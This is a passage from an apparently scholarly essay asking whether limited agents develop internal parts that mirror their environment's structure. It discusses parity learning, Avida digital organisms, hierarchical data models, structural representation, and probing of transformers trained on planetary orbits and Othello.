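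*The Sample Complexity of Smooth Boosting and the Tightness of the Hardcore Theorem* (2024) describes a surprising example of sharing, Uhlig's mass production theorem. Suppose guards at several doors all apply the same complicated test, with n yes-or-no signals at each door. In 1949 Shannon proved that almost all such tests need a circuit with on the order of 2ⁿ/n gates, which is nearly as large as a table listing the right answer for every case. Uhlig showed that a single circuit of the same order of size can apply the test at all the doors at once and combine the answers, without a separate circuit for each door. The circuit shares internal parts across the doors even though no door's situation contains another's.

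The same rule holds at every door, and this circuit could be said to reflect that regularity. But that is different from situations being composed of smaller situations. The theorem also requires the test to be the same everywhere. The same paper proves that when each door has a different test, the resources needed can grow with the number of tests that the combined answer depends on.

The exact gate counts do not carry over to brains, because a nerve cell that adds up hundreds of signals can do in one step what takes many logic gates. But the examples still refute the claim that reuse must copy the structure of the external triggers.

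### When shared parts interfere

Counting parts also ignores when the agent needs them. In the ambush, one tank detector is enough because freezing and fleeing both require it to be on. But a soldier might have to keep track of a tank on the left while checking whether a shape on the right is also a tank. With only one detector, the soldier can mistake the signal caused by the first tank for evidence that the shape is a tank.

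In *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control*, Musslick, Saxe and colleagues describe a 1975 experiment by Shaffer that illustrates the problem in people. After a little practice, participants managed reasonably well at repeating speech aloud while copy-typing a written text. They found it virtually impossible, even after long practice, to type the speech they heard while reading the text aloud, although this used the same ears, eyes, voices and hands. The paper's explanation is that repeating speech uses an internal code for sounds and copy-typing uses a separate code for spelling, whereas typing heard speech and reading aloud each need both codes, for different words.

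Sharing also speeds up learning, an advantage the cost calculation leaves out. Musslick, Saxe and colleagues (2017), in *Multitasking Capability Versus Learning Efficiency in Neural Network Architectures*, studied the two effects together in small artificial neural networks. Each network had 45 input units for a stimulus, nine units specifying the task, a middle layer of 100 units, and 15 output units in three groups of five. Each task linked five of the stimulus inputs to one output group, where the network had to activate the correct unit. The researchers varied how many inputs were shared by tasks with different output groups, from none to all five. They trained 100 networks at each of the six levels of overlap, one task at a time, and then switched on two tasks together.

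The more the tasks overlapped, the more similar their connections to the middle layer became, and the worse the networks were at doing two tasks at once. Even tasks with no inputs or outputs in common could interfere with each other. For example, one task might link shapes to hand movements, a second shapes to speech, and a third colours to speech. If the first two share a representation of shape, performing the first also sends signals towards speech, where they disturb the third.

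To check that sharing was the cause, the researchers varied how similar the tasks' connections were before training. When the tasks had all their inputs in common, networks that started with more similar connections learned faster but did worse at performing tasks simultaneously. When the tasks had less in common, similar connections sped up learning less but still harmed simultaneous performance, so sharing is not worthwhile when it has no basis in the environment.

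Musslick and colleagues also derived the trade-off for a simplified network that they could analyse exactly. It has M groups of inputs and M groups of outputs, and its tasks can link any input group to any output group. If all tasks that use the same inputs share connections, the network learns √M times faster than it would learn one task alone, but it can perform only one task at a time. If the designer divides the outputs into Q sets, each with its own middle units, then up to Q tasks can run at once. The learning time t then satisfies

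t² ∝ Q/M

With 16 groups of inputs and outputs, full sharing makes learning four times faster. The speedup falls to a factor of two if four tasks can run at once, and disappears if 16 can.

These results support part of Thornton's argument, since similarities among tasks in the environment led to similarities inside the networks. But every simulated network had the same 100 middle units, and none was penalized for using more of them. The sharing came from how the networks learned, so it is not evidence that a shortage of units leads to sharing. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) points out that the early studies covered only shallow networks and simple tasks.

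Musslick and Cohen (2019) found that the harm from shared representations depends on how strongly the tasks conflict. Network size seems to matter less. Musslick and colleagues cite earlier simulations and analysis in which even large networks lost much of their ability to multitask as overlap increased. Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2021), in *Topological limits to the parallel processing capability of network architectures*, also describe a basic tension between the flexibility of sharing and the number of independent tasks a network can run in parallel.

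An agent may still benefit from accepting the interference. In *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020) modelled an ideal agent that chooses between shared and separate representations to maximise its expected reward. Over a wide range of conditions, it chose shared representations, which gave it faster learning at the start but worse multitasking in the long run.

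An agent can also choose something between sharing everything and sharing nothing, by keeping several copies of the shared design. In the example with ten elements and 45 pairs, one copy requires 145 units of resources. Two complete copies require 290 and allow any two of the behaviours to run at once without interference. Even seven copies require 1,015, slightly less than the 1,045 for private detectors throughout. An agent that has to do a few things at the same time can therefore use several copies and still save resources, and each copy mirrors the way the pairs consist of elements.

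## Can learning or evolution find the parts worth reusing?

An economical design helps an agent only if learning or evolution can find it. *Trading spaces* (Clark and Thornton, 1997) argues that trial-and-error search is often hopeless unless earlier learning has supplied some of the parts. The argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of regularity.

A type-1 regularity shows in the frequencies of the raw data. If a walk follows the rattle of the lead nine times in ten, a dog can learn the connection just by registering how often the two go together. A type-2 regularity shows only after recoding, which means replacing the original values with others calculated from them. An earlier draft, *Trading Spaces* (1993), gives a small example with two input numbers and an output of 0 or 1. The last column contains the recoded value:

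| First number | Second number | Output | Difference between the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first number alone doesn't help predict the output, because each of its values occurs once with each output. The second helps only a little, because the output is 1 in two of the three cases where the second number is 2, and in one of the three where it is 1. But the output is 1 exactly when the numbers differ by 1, so a learner given the difference as an input can learn the rule directly from the frequencies.

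The hard part, as with the prey robot, is finding this calculation among infinitely many others. Clark and Thornton concluded that brute-force search will not generally succeed. They also thought that such problems are common even for simple animals and robots. One example in the draft is a simulated robot that must approach small objects and stay away from large ones. A small object nearby can look as wide as a large one far off, so the robot has to relate apparent width to closeness. The animal that attacks small mammals and freezes in front of large ones may face this problem before it meets a family group.

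Chater (1997), in *What is the type-1/type-2 distinction?*, objected that the distinction is not well-defined. In his view, the two classes include many functions that no computer could calculate, yet exclude trivial ones such as identity, where the output repeats the input. He also thought that the two classes seem to cover the same problems. He has a point, because the right recoding turns a type-2 regularity into a type-1 regularity, so the label describes a problem together with its encoding. This matters less for an agent with fixed senses, since they determine its initial encoding.

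*Parity* (Thornton, 1995) shows how much the encoding can matter. Thornton used sixteen statements, such as "person consumes heat" and "computer dislikes silicon", each with the answer yes or no. When the networks had one input for each position in the statement, training by backpropagation did not enable them to answer a statement left out of training. They succeeded when each possible word had its own on-off input, and they needed only two hidden units. An agent with suitable senses may therefore not need to build any reusable parts.

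### Four lamps and a missing pattern

Parity is a pure type-2 problem. Suppose again that an agent should act when an odd number of four lamps are lit, two in the kitchen and two in the hall. The first kitchen lamp is lit in eight of the sixteen possible patterns, and the agent should act in four of those eight, so this lamp alone gives no information about whether to act. Even three lamps together give none, because whether the total is odd still depends on the fourth.

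Now leave out the pattern in which both kitchen lamps are lit and both hall lamps are dark. The correct response to it is to do nothing, since two is even. The frequencies in the other fifteen patterns suggest the opposite:

| What the agent takes into account | Remaining patterns that match | Matching patterns in which it should act |
|---|---|---|
| First kitchen lamp lit | 7 | 4 |
| Both kitchen lamps lit | 3 | 2 |
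| Both kitchen lamps lit, first hall lamp dark | 1 | 1 |

Changing any one lamp changes the right response, so the four patterns most similar to the missing one all require the opposite response. The more weight the agent gives to similar patterns, the stronger its evidence for the wrong response.

Thornton trained networks with middle layers of 3 to 80 units on fifteen of the sixteen patterns, and collected 20 successful runs for each size. The networks made almost no errors on those fifteen, but they tended to do much worse than chance on the missing one. In the 1993 draft, which left out four patterns at a time, the networks never did much better than chance on those four.

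Backpropagation favoured the wrong answer in this test, which matters because an agent in a real environment benefits if the process that shapes it favours the regularities that hold there. In fairness to backpropagation, fifteen patterns do not logically determine the answer to the sixteenth, and "an odd number of lamps" is the right continuation only because the experimenter chose it.

Other researchers showed that fairly simple changes can reverse this preference. In *Constraining Solution Space to Improve Generalization*, a commentary on the 1997 article, Bullinaria used no learning method. He drew a network's connection strengths at random and kept any set that gave the right answers for fifteen patterns. The network had four middle units and 25 adjustable numbers. Finding 20 solutions took 11.8 billion attempts, and all 20 gave the wrong answer for the missing pattern. He then required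 the network to treat its four inputs alike, which left 13 adjustable numbers. Finding 20 solutions now took 16.3 million attempts, and he noted that the symmetry guarantees the right answer for the missing pattern.

The constraint works because a network that treats all lamps alike can respond only to how many are lit. If it does nothing for five of the six patterns with two lit lamps, it must also do nothing for the sixth. This reasoning does not cover the patterns with no lamps or all four lit, since no other pattern has the same number. The constraint made the search about 700 times shorter without any earlier learning. The constrained network has as many units and connections as the original but fewer independent settings, so the constraint resembles a short genome more than a small brain. The network also finds the rule without having a part for the kitchen or the hall.

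Using different components can also help. An ordinary unit responds more strongly the more input it receives. *A Strategy for Handling Type-2 Problems* (Berkeley, 1997) used units that respond most strongly to one particular total and less to anything above or below it. With two lamps, a single unit of this kind, tuned to a total of one, computes exclusive-or. Berkeley ran 176 simulations of the four-input problem, 11 for each choice of missing pattern. In 97 of them the network learned the other fifteen patterns, and 63% of those networks also got the missing one right. That is only about a third of all the runs, but Clark and Thornton had seen no successes.

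Bullinaria thought that if such constraints count as recoding, the boundary between type-1 and type-2 regularities becomes fuzzy. It seems best to treat the distinction as a matter of degree. How hard a regularity is to find depends on the agent's senses, its components and the process that shapes it. The agent faces Clark and Thornton's infinite search only when none of these helps.

### How earlier parts shorten the search

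Clark and Thornton's remedy was to reuse what the learner has already learned. The learner first finds some type-1 regularities and builds a detector for each. The detectors' outputs then become additional inputs, and their frequencies may reveal a relation that was invisible in the raw data. In Thornton's prey robot, the variables for slow and fast approaches were inputs of this kind.

The 1993 draft illustrates the idea with poker. A learner that can only subtract numbers and test them for equality has to learn when one hand beats another. It can detect a straight, five cards in sequence, by checking that each card is one higher than the card before, and two pairs by testing cards for equality. Another detector can combine these results and respond when a straight meets two pairs. The dependencies among the detectors mirror the structure of the contest, which consists of hands made up of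 cards. However, Clark and Thornton worked out this arrangement themselves rather than finding it with a learning method. They also pointed out that a different recoding could reveal the same regularity, so a learner could succeed without these particular parts.

Their other examples include a network that Jeffrey Elman used to study how grammar is learned. It failed when trained on complex sentences from the start, but succeeded when it began with simple sentences or when Elman at first cleared its memory after every third or fourth word. Bullinaria considered this a poor example, because the network did not generalise and was not powerful enough to learn even its training data.

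Separate rewards greatly reduce the number of combinations that have to be tried. Suppose the soldier receives 20 raw signals. A tank detector has to join two particular signals, an infantry detector has to join another two, and fleeing from an ambush requires both detectors. If only fleeing brings a reward, the soldier has to find both pairs at once. There are 190 possible pairs, and 17,955 ways to choose two of them. But if freezing in front of a tank and attacking infantry are also rewarded, each pair can be found separately in at most 190 attempts. The two new detectors bring the number of available signals to 22, so finding the part that joins them takes at most another 231 attempts, for a total of no more than 611. The difference grows quickly with more components, because separate rewards make the possibilities add up instead of multiplying.

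The last step is also easy for the soldier. Once he has both detectors, he should flee only when both are on, and this shows in the frequencies. The last step is harder with the lamps. Rewarding the learner separately for responding to an odd number of lit lamps in the kitchen and in the hall would give it two useful parts, but combining them is again an exclusive-or. The final regularity is therefore still type-2, although the learner faces only four combinations instead of sixteen.

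The agent's repertoire therefore affects which parts it can find as well as which parts are worth having. In the earlier example with ten elements and 45 pairs, an agent that responded only to pairs still saved resources by having a detector for each element. But if no behaviour depends on a single element, a half-finished set of these detectors may bring no benefit. A process that keeps only immediate improvements could end up with a separate cue for each pair, using more than three times the resources.

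### Digital organisms

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested how much intermediate rewards matter. They used Avida, a software platform in which small programs copy themselves, with occasional random errors, and compete for the energy they need to run. Each program is a loop of instructions drawn from 26 types. The ancestor had 50 instructions and could only copy itself.

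A program gained energy faster if it computed any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 binary digits. The hardest was EQU, which outputs 1 wherever its two inputs have the same digit. EQU is the opposite of the museum guard's exclusive-or, so it also depends on how the inputs relate. NAND was the only logical instruction available, and EQU requires at least five NAND operations. Computing EQU multiplied a program's energy supply by 32, while computing either of the two simplest functions doubled it.

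The researchers varied which functions earned a reward:

| Functions with a reward | Populations | Populations in which EQU evolved |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The middle row covers 36 different sets of rewards, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved at least once under every set, so no particular simpler function was necessary. But evolution needed some simpler functions, and Lenski and colleagues concluded that complex functions evolved by building on simpler ones, "provided that these were also selectively favoured".

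They also checked whether EQU used existing parts. In one population, they took the first program that could compute EQU and replaced its 60 instructions one at a time with a blank instruction. This is an intervention, since it changes an internal part to see how behaviour changes. Replacing any one of 35 instructions stopped the program from computing EQU, and 22 of those were also necessary for simpler functions. Only one of the 35 was new in that program, and the others had all appeared earlier in ancestors that could not compute EQU.

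This is good evidence that reuse can arise without foresight, but we can't learn much from it about whether scarcity causes reuse. Each program received basic energy in proportion to its length, so longer programs had more energy for the extra work of copying themselves. Programs also tended to grow before EQU appeared, and the first to compute it had between 49 and 356 instructions. Reuse evolved because programs could build on existing instructions, without the penalty for extra parts that Thornton's argument relies on and that some later simulations of evolution included.

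In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that produced EQU also removed at least one function that the parent had performed. A soldier might similarly learn to flee from ambushes but lose the ability to freeze in front of a lone tank. In the population studied most closely, EQU first appeared at step 111 of the line of descent, counting only generations that differed from their parents. Programs in this line could not reliably perform all nine functions until step 306. It thus seems easier, at least at first, to take over an existing part for a new function than to share it between the old function and the new one.

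The same population shows why some designs are hard to reach. Just before EQU appeared, a mutation destroyed the program's ability to compute NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first program that could compute EQU, the program lost that ability. A process that rejected every harmful change would have missed this route to EQU.

Sharing instructions is also weaker than mirroring. All nine functions need instructions that read inputs and deliver outputs, and some of the 22 shared instructions may have done only such routine work. The populations also arrived at quite different programs, in which EQU depended on anywhere from 17 to 43 instructions. (The lowest figure is probably too low, because that program had duplicate parts that could stand in for one another.)

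### Hierarchies without separate rewards

A learner can sometimes find intermediate parts even when it is rewarded only for the final answer. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) introduced the random hierarchy model, which generates artificial data, to examine how this happens. Each example starts with a label. Fixed rules, chosen at random in advance, replace the label with a string of symbols, then replace each symbol with a string of lower-level symbols, and so on. The network receives only the lowest level and has to recover the label.

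At each level, a symbol has m interchangeable replacements, much like synonyms. Each replacement contains s symbols, and there are L levels, so the network receives s^L symbols. In the notation of *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026), the number of training examples needed grows roughly as follows:

Deep network, with a layer for each level: m^L

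Shallow network: m^(s^L)

With ten synonyms, strings of two symbols and four levels, there are 16 input symbols. Ignoring constant factors, the deep network needs about 10,000 examples and the shallow one about 10^16. In the 2023 experiments, networks that learned the task developed a hierarchical representation that mirrored how the data were composed, although their training did not reward them for recognising the intermediate symbols.

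The networks could do this because low-level strings correlate with the label. Synonymous strings correlate with it in the same way, so a network can learn to treat them alike, and then do the same one level up. In Clark and Thornton's terms, there is a type-1 regularity in the data at every level. Four-lamp parity can also be solved hierarchically, by finding the parity of each pair and then combining the two results, but no part correlates with the answer. So besides a hierarchical environment, the learner needs some sign that it has found a useful part, either a separate reward or a correlation with the final result.

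Later studies have refined these figures. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) applied the model to diffusion models, networks that learn to generate data by removing noise. These networks needed about m^(L+1) examples, or 100,000 in the case above, to learn all the rules. With fewer examples, they produced data that followed the rules locally but did not fit together as a whole. An agent with little experience might similarly mirror the small-scale structure of its surroundings and miss the rest.

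*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models* describes the original figures for deep and shallow networks as conjectures based on numerical results and heuristic arguments, and addresses how to prove what deep networks can learn. It also says that some hierarchical functions may be difficult even for deep networks. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) considers networks that learn from their own internal features instead of the raw symbols. It discusses CLAPP, a method that learned the hierarchy without backpropagation but still needed about m^L examples in a version with extra supervision. Whether the basic version could learn from about m³ examples remains open. That would be 1,000 examples in the case above, regardless of the number of levels.

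Training data is the scarce resource in all these results. They suggest that an agent with few examples to learn from does better if it copies the hierarchy in its environment, but they do not show that an agent with few internal parts will do so.

### When stored responses run out

Limited memory provides a more direct reason to expect internal models. Suppose an agent stores a fixed number of situations, each with a response that works well in it. In a new situation, it uses the response stored for the most similar one. Let d be the average distance from a new situation to the nearest stored one, where distance measures how much two situations differ. Let g(r) be the greatest distance at which a borrowed response still achieves a fraction r of the best possible result. Stored responses are no longer good enough when

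d > g(r)

The agent then does better if it infers the state of its surroundings from what it observes and works out a response. A more varied environment or a smaller memory makes d larger. On this argument, limited memory favours a model, whereas Brooks thought models were a poor use of a robot's resources.

Delayed effects give an agent more reason to represent the structure of its environment. If an action affects the agent's reward only through a chain of intermediate events, the best action can depend on everything else that influences those events. An agent that represents more of the chain can take more of these influences into account. But gradual learning or evolution may stop before it produces such an agent. If a simple rule already controls something that usually accompanies the reward, a rule that tracks the reward itself may add too little benefit to replace it.

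The argument assumes that similar situations usually call for similar responses. With the lamps, the most similar patterns call for opposite responses, so a stored response can be wrong even when the current pattern closely matches the stored one. The argument also overlooks that an agent with too little memory for its responses may have too little for a model as well, or that the process that shapes the agent may never find one.

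Even when the argument succeeds, it gives an agent a reason to calculate responses instead of storing them, and the calculation need not mirror much of the environment. For 20 lamps, a complete table of responses has 1,048,576 entries, while the smallest parity circuit has 57 gates. An agent that cannot store the table has good reason to use the circuit, but the circuit need not match the rooms, as with four lamps.

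## What counts as mirroring, and how can one test for it?

To test whether an agent's internal parts match its surroundings, a researcher first has to decide what counts as a match. This is hard because some correspondence exists between almost any two structures. For example, a researcher could pair ten nerve cells with ten kitchen objects in any order, then call two objects partners whenever their cells are connected. The connections among the cells would match the partnerships among the objects perfectly, but only because the researcher invented the partnerships to fit.

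Using a real relation between internal parts helps, but only if the researcher can't choose afterwards which part goes with which situation. In Thornton's model of the ambush, one part draws on two others, just as the ambush includes tanks and infantry. If the pairing could be chosen afterwards, every agent in which one part draws on two others would seem to mirror an ambush. The pairing should instead depend on what activates each part. Any of the three parts could then be the one that draws on the other two, and only one of these arrangements is right, so random wiring would match a third of the time. A match is stronger evidence when the repertoire is larger. In the example with ten elements and 45 pairs, the part for each pair could draw on any of 45 combinations of two detectors, so random wiring would almost never get all 45 parts right.

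The internal structure can also be coarser than the external one, as in a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves relations but may merge distinct elements. If the soldier has a single detector for tanks and armoured cars, the part for an ambush can still draw on that detector, so the relation is preserved even though the distinction between the vehicles is lost. An agent with a single part that responds to everything has merged all the elements and has no relations left to compare. A claim of mirroring therefore has to specify in advance which elements, relations and distinctions the agent should preserve.

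The agent must also use the match. The philosopher Nicholas Shea illustrates this with vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher up than leopards, and leopards higher up than snakes, so some ordering of the calls corresponds to height. But the monkeys respond to each call separately and do nothing with the order, so Shea would say that they do not exploit the correspondence.

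### Are triggers only relays?

When a visitor presses a doorbell, the button closes a circuit and the bell rings. The current in the wire reliably accompanies visitors, but few people would say that it represents them, because it only passes an effect along. In 2007 the philosopher William Ramsey argued that detectors in general work this way, and so are not representations. His objection applies to internal triggers. A tank sets off the freezing trigger, which sets off freezing, and calling the trigger a representation of the tank seems to add nothing to this explanation. Connecting two triggers to a third only makes a larger circuit, like a bell that rings when someone presses two buttons at once. The soldier's mistake about the truck doesn't show that the trigger is a representation either, since a doorbell can also ring because of a short circuit.

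Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, respond by defending a narrower class of representations, in which structural resemblance to the thing represented makes a causal difference to success. Their main example is the rat's hippocampus, a brain region with cells that fire when the rat is in particular places. How often two of these cells fire together corresponds to where their places lie relative to each other. If the rat uses this correspondence, distorting it should make the rat worse at finding food in a familiar maze, and greater distortion should do more harm.

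Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that the map's resemblance to the maze helps cause this result, which a critic might attribute to the cells alone. They separate what the rat does from how well it does. Changing the cells changes the rat's path, but whether it still finds the food also depends on the maze. If someone altered the maze to fit the distorted map, the rat could do as well as before. This thought experiment explains what an intervention on mirroring, as opposed to one on a brain, would have to show. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also doubt that limited agents could come close to mirroring the world's full complexity. A more detailed map takes more time and computation, and past some point additional resemblance may even reduce success.

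Gładziejewski and Miłkowski contrast the rat's map with a thermostat whose metal strip bends as the room warms, so that the order of its shapes matches the order of the temperatures. Suppose someone replaces the strip with one whose shape at 33° is closer to its shape at 17° than to its shape at 34°. The thermostat works as well as before, as long as each shape still switches the furnace correctly. Because the thermostat never depended on the order, they classify the strip as a detector. They add that a structural representation gives the agent some control from within. Someone who turns left at the church only reacts to the church, while a driver who follows a navigation system acts on what it predicts and can also use it to plan a trip for next week.

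Other philosophers think this difference is only one of degree. A thermometer that moves with every degree resembles the temperature, and so does one that moves every two degrees. If the steps keep getting larger, it eventually becomes a frost alarm with two states, which is a simple detector, and there is no obvious point at which the resemblance stopped. Success depends on correspondence for detectors too, because a soldier whose detector no longer responds to tanks will freeze at the wrong times. Maley's *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* argues that structural representations are just analog ones, of which liquid thermometers are typical, and this seems to put the thermometer in the same class as the map. Even Miłkowski, in *Szaleństwo, a nie metoda*, argues that Gładziejewski should not claim that only structural representations are genuine, and attributes this claim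 to Gładziejewski's reliance on Ramsey's classification.

Thornton's soldier falls between the thermostat and the rat. Suppose someone disconnects his fleeing trigger from the infantry detector and connects it to a rain detector instead. The soldier now flees from tanks in wet weather and stays put in an ordinary ambush. If the enemy switched to ambushes with tanks alone, and only in the rain, he would do well again. His success therefore depends on whether his wiring matches the composition of the danger, which would not be true of a set of unrelated detectors. But the wiring only lets him react, not consider an ambush that has not happened, so by the stricter standard he has no structural representation.

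Whether to call the soldier's triggers representations matters less here than it does to Ramsey. The prediction is about how an agent's parts are related and whether its behaviour depends on those relations, so it could be true of an agent made entirely of relays.

### Decoding

In the most common test, researchers record the agent's internal activity while it faces known situations, then train a simple function, called a probe, to predict the situation from the recording. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the recorded values. Its score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 if the probe does no better than always guessing the average.

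For example, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the paths of planets. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own list of 768 numbers, which started out random and could be adjusted by training. The network therefore started with no information about which intervals were neighbours. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, later applied a linear probe to these lists and recovered the true coordinates with an R² of about 0.86, so the network had learned only roughly where the intervals lay. When they plotted a circular orbit using the recovered coordinates, it appeared as four blurred clouds.

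Such a score means little without controls. Random lists give an R² near zero here, so the 0.86 reflects something produced by training. But Liu and colleagues note that this baseline depends on having far more intervals than numbers per list. With more numbers than intervals, a probe could fit even random lists. A flexible probe causes a similar problem because it may compute the answer itself from information that the agent never combined. Researchers can check for this by training the probe on arbitrary labels. If it learns these as easily as the real ones, its success reflects its own flexibility more than what the agent represents. Researchers should also test the probe on situations it was not trained on.

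Even a well-controlled probe tests only the descriptions of the environment that the researcher chooses. Vafa and colleagues cite work on networks trained on the board game Othello, in which probes gave different results depending on how the researchers described the board. One description labelled the pieces by colour, and the other took account of whose turn it was. Both contain the same information once the player to move is known, so the results differed because of the form in which the network holds that information. If a probe can decode several descriptions equally well, it cannot show which of them the network uses. Similarly, a proof that one can extract a model from an agent's policy, or decision rule, need not identify any internal part that the agent uses to choose its actions.

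For trigger reuse, decoding can locate a candidate for the tank detector but cannot show that the soldier has only one, because decoding would score equally well on a soldier with separate tank detectors for freezing and fleeing.

### Information beyond the senses

A probe can also succeed for a trivial reason, which is that the agent's sensors already contain the answer. Marstaller and colleagues exclude this part by definition, and their measure of representation makes the definition exact:

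R = H(E:M|S) = H(E|S) − H(E|S,M)

E is the state of the environment, S the state of the sensors and M the state of everything else in the agent, including the outputs that move it. H is uncertainty in bits, so H(E|S) is the uncertainty about the environment that remains for someone who knows the sensor readings. R is how much this uncertainty falls when that person also learns the internal state. (It has nothing to do with the R² of a probe.)

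Suppose a certain reading is equally likely to come from a small block or a large one, so the uncertainty about size is 1 bit. If an internal part keeps information from earlier readings and always indicates the right size, it removes all the uncertainty, and R is 1 bit for that reading. If the part indicates the right size only three times in four, R is about 0.19 bits.

Marstaller and colleagues used the measure on simulated agents that had to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. The world was a 20-by-20 grid whose left and right edges joined, and the agent moved along the bottom row. Blocks two or four squares wide fell diagonally, to the left or the right, and reached the bottom after 20 steps. The agent had four upward-facing sensors, with a blind gap of two squares in the middle. Only three of the eight possible readings identified the block's size, so the agent had to compare readings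 from different moments, which also revealed the block's direction.

The researchers evolved two kinds of controller, each with four sensor nodes, two output nodes and ten internal nodes. One kind connected its nodes with logic gates, and the other used the weighted sums of an ordinary neural network. Each population contained 100 agents. In every generation, each agent faced all 80 combinations of starting position, size and direction, and the more successful agents were more likely to leave mutated copies. The researchers did 200 runs of 10,000 generations for each kind of controller.

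| | Logic gates | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached a perfect score | 18 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Correlation between R and fitness at the end | 0.55 | −0.10 |

On average, R rose over the generations in both types of agent, and it rose further in those with logic gates. At the end, fitter logic-gate agents tended to have higher R. The neural networks showed no such tendency (the correlation was −0.10 and not statistically significant), although the best of them made the right decision in 77 of the 80 cases. Marstaller and colleagues suspect that neural networks of this type find it harder to store information about the environment.

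The measurement may be part of the reason. The internal nodes of the neural networks took values between −1 and 1, and the researchers recorded only whether each value was above zero. Discarding detail in M can lower R but never raise it, so the measure could have missed information that a network kept in finer differences. The researchers argue that making continuous values discrete introduces no bias, but they assumed fine steps when deriving this, and their conversion used only two steps.

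The correlation between R and success in the logic-gate agents is also less informative than it looks, because M includes the outputs. An agent that moves one way for small blocks and another way for large ones, on the same sensor reading, has a positive R whatever happens between its sensors and outputs, so some link between R and success is to be expected in this task. Better evidence that the internal nodes mattered is that, as the logic-gate agents evolved, current sensor readings at first predicted the next movement increasingly well, then less well.

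The researchers also measured R separately for four features: whether any sensor was active, which side the block was on, its size and its direction. They acknowledged that this list reflected their own view of what mattered. In one perfect agent, which used six of its ten internal nodes, some nodes carried information mainly about one feature and others about several. Marstaller and colleagues describe representations as generally "smeared" over several nodes, and a pair of nodes can carry more information about a feature than the two carry separately. A search for one detector per feature could miss such a representation.

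R is a good measure of memory, but it does not measure mirroring in Thornton's sense. If the soldier's detectors respond immediately to what he sees, his sensor readings determine their state, and R is zero even if his wiring copies the composition of an ambush exactly. An agent that only stored its last few readings could have a high R without any detector for a block's size or direction. Measuring trigger reuse requires looking at how the parts depend on each other.

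### How an agent extends what it has learned

Another test is to teach the agent something new and see how it generalises. Vafa and colleagues call their version an inductive bias probe, after a learner's tendency to extend limited data in one way instead of another. The researcher specifies the states the environment can be in and creates many small tasks in which the right answer depends only on the state. The researcher then fine-tunes the network (trains it a little further) on each task and examines its answers to new inputs. If the network organises its inputs by these states, it should give the same answer to two inputs that lead to the same state, and should often give different answers when the states differ.

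One environment was a row of up to five positions. The network received a list of moves, each a step left, a step right or a pause, always starting from the first position. A step right followed by a step left leads to the same state as two pauses. After learning to predict legal moves, a network received 100 small tasks, each with 100 examples and a random answer of 0 or 1 for every state. The researchers ran the same test on untrained networks and on networks that had learned Othello, where the state is the arrangement of pieces. The table gives some of the scores, with 1 for perfect agreement with the states and 0 for none:

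| Network | Same answer for the same state | Different answers for different states |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, five positions, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Transformer, five positions, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, five positions, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| LSTM, five positions, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, Othello, untrained | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, Othello, trained | 0.70 | 0.62 |

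An LSTM is an older type of network that passes a memory from each step to the next. With five positions, every trained network's top prediction was always a legal move, so looking only at the predictions would not have revealed these differences. In Othello, training made the transformer worse at telling boards apart.

Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason, which is that the networks tended to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still produced a board with the right legal moves. The network had kept the distinctions that its task rewarded, much as the actions available to an agent determine which distinctions are worth detecting. But treating such boards alike can lose some of the game's structure, because two boards that allow the same moves now may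 allow different ones a turn later.

The orbit network had 109 million adjustable numbers, learned from 10 million simulated solar systems, and predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on small tasks that depended on the Newtonian state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies), it gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

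They also fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. For each of five samples of solar systems, they had a program search for a formula that fitted the network's predictions. It found five different formulas, none of them Newton's, and three did not include the distance. When they gave a simple learner the true state, the same search recovered the correct law. The network had apparently learned to extend orbits without learning anything it could readily use to predict forces.

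Liu and colleagues replied that the problem was how the network received its data. They simulated single planets, gave their networks coordinates as continuous numbers, and added some noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions a network could use. With 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but the forces with an R² of only about 0.9. With two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the forces and about 0.9 for the ellipse. They interpret this to mean that a network using many past positions fits an ellipse to them and continues the curve, as Kepler might have done, while a network using only a few works out the force, as Newton did.

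Limiting memory therefore seems to have changed which structure the network learned. Both structures are real features of planetary motion, so a researcher who asked only whether the network mirrored "the orbit" could have answered yes in either case. Networks with limited memory also predicted less accurately than those with longer memories.

But this evidence comes entirely from linear probes, which are especially weak evidence here. Over a short time step, the force along each axis is roughly proportional to the planet's next coordinate, minus twice the current one, plus the previous one. Because this is a weighted sum of positions, a linear probe may recover the force from a network that receives two positions and accurately predicts a third, even if the network never used the force to make its prediction. Liu and colleagues also did not repeat the test on new tasks, so they have not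 shown that their short-memory networks would pass it.

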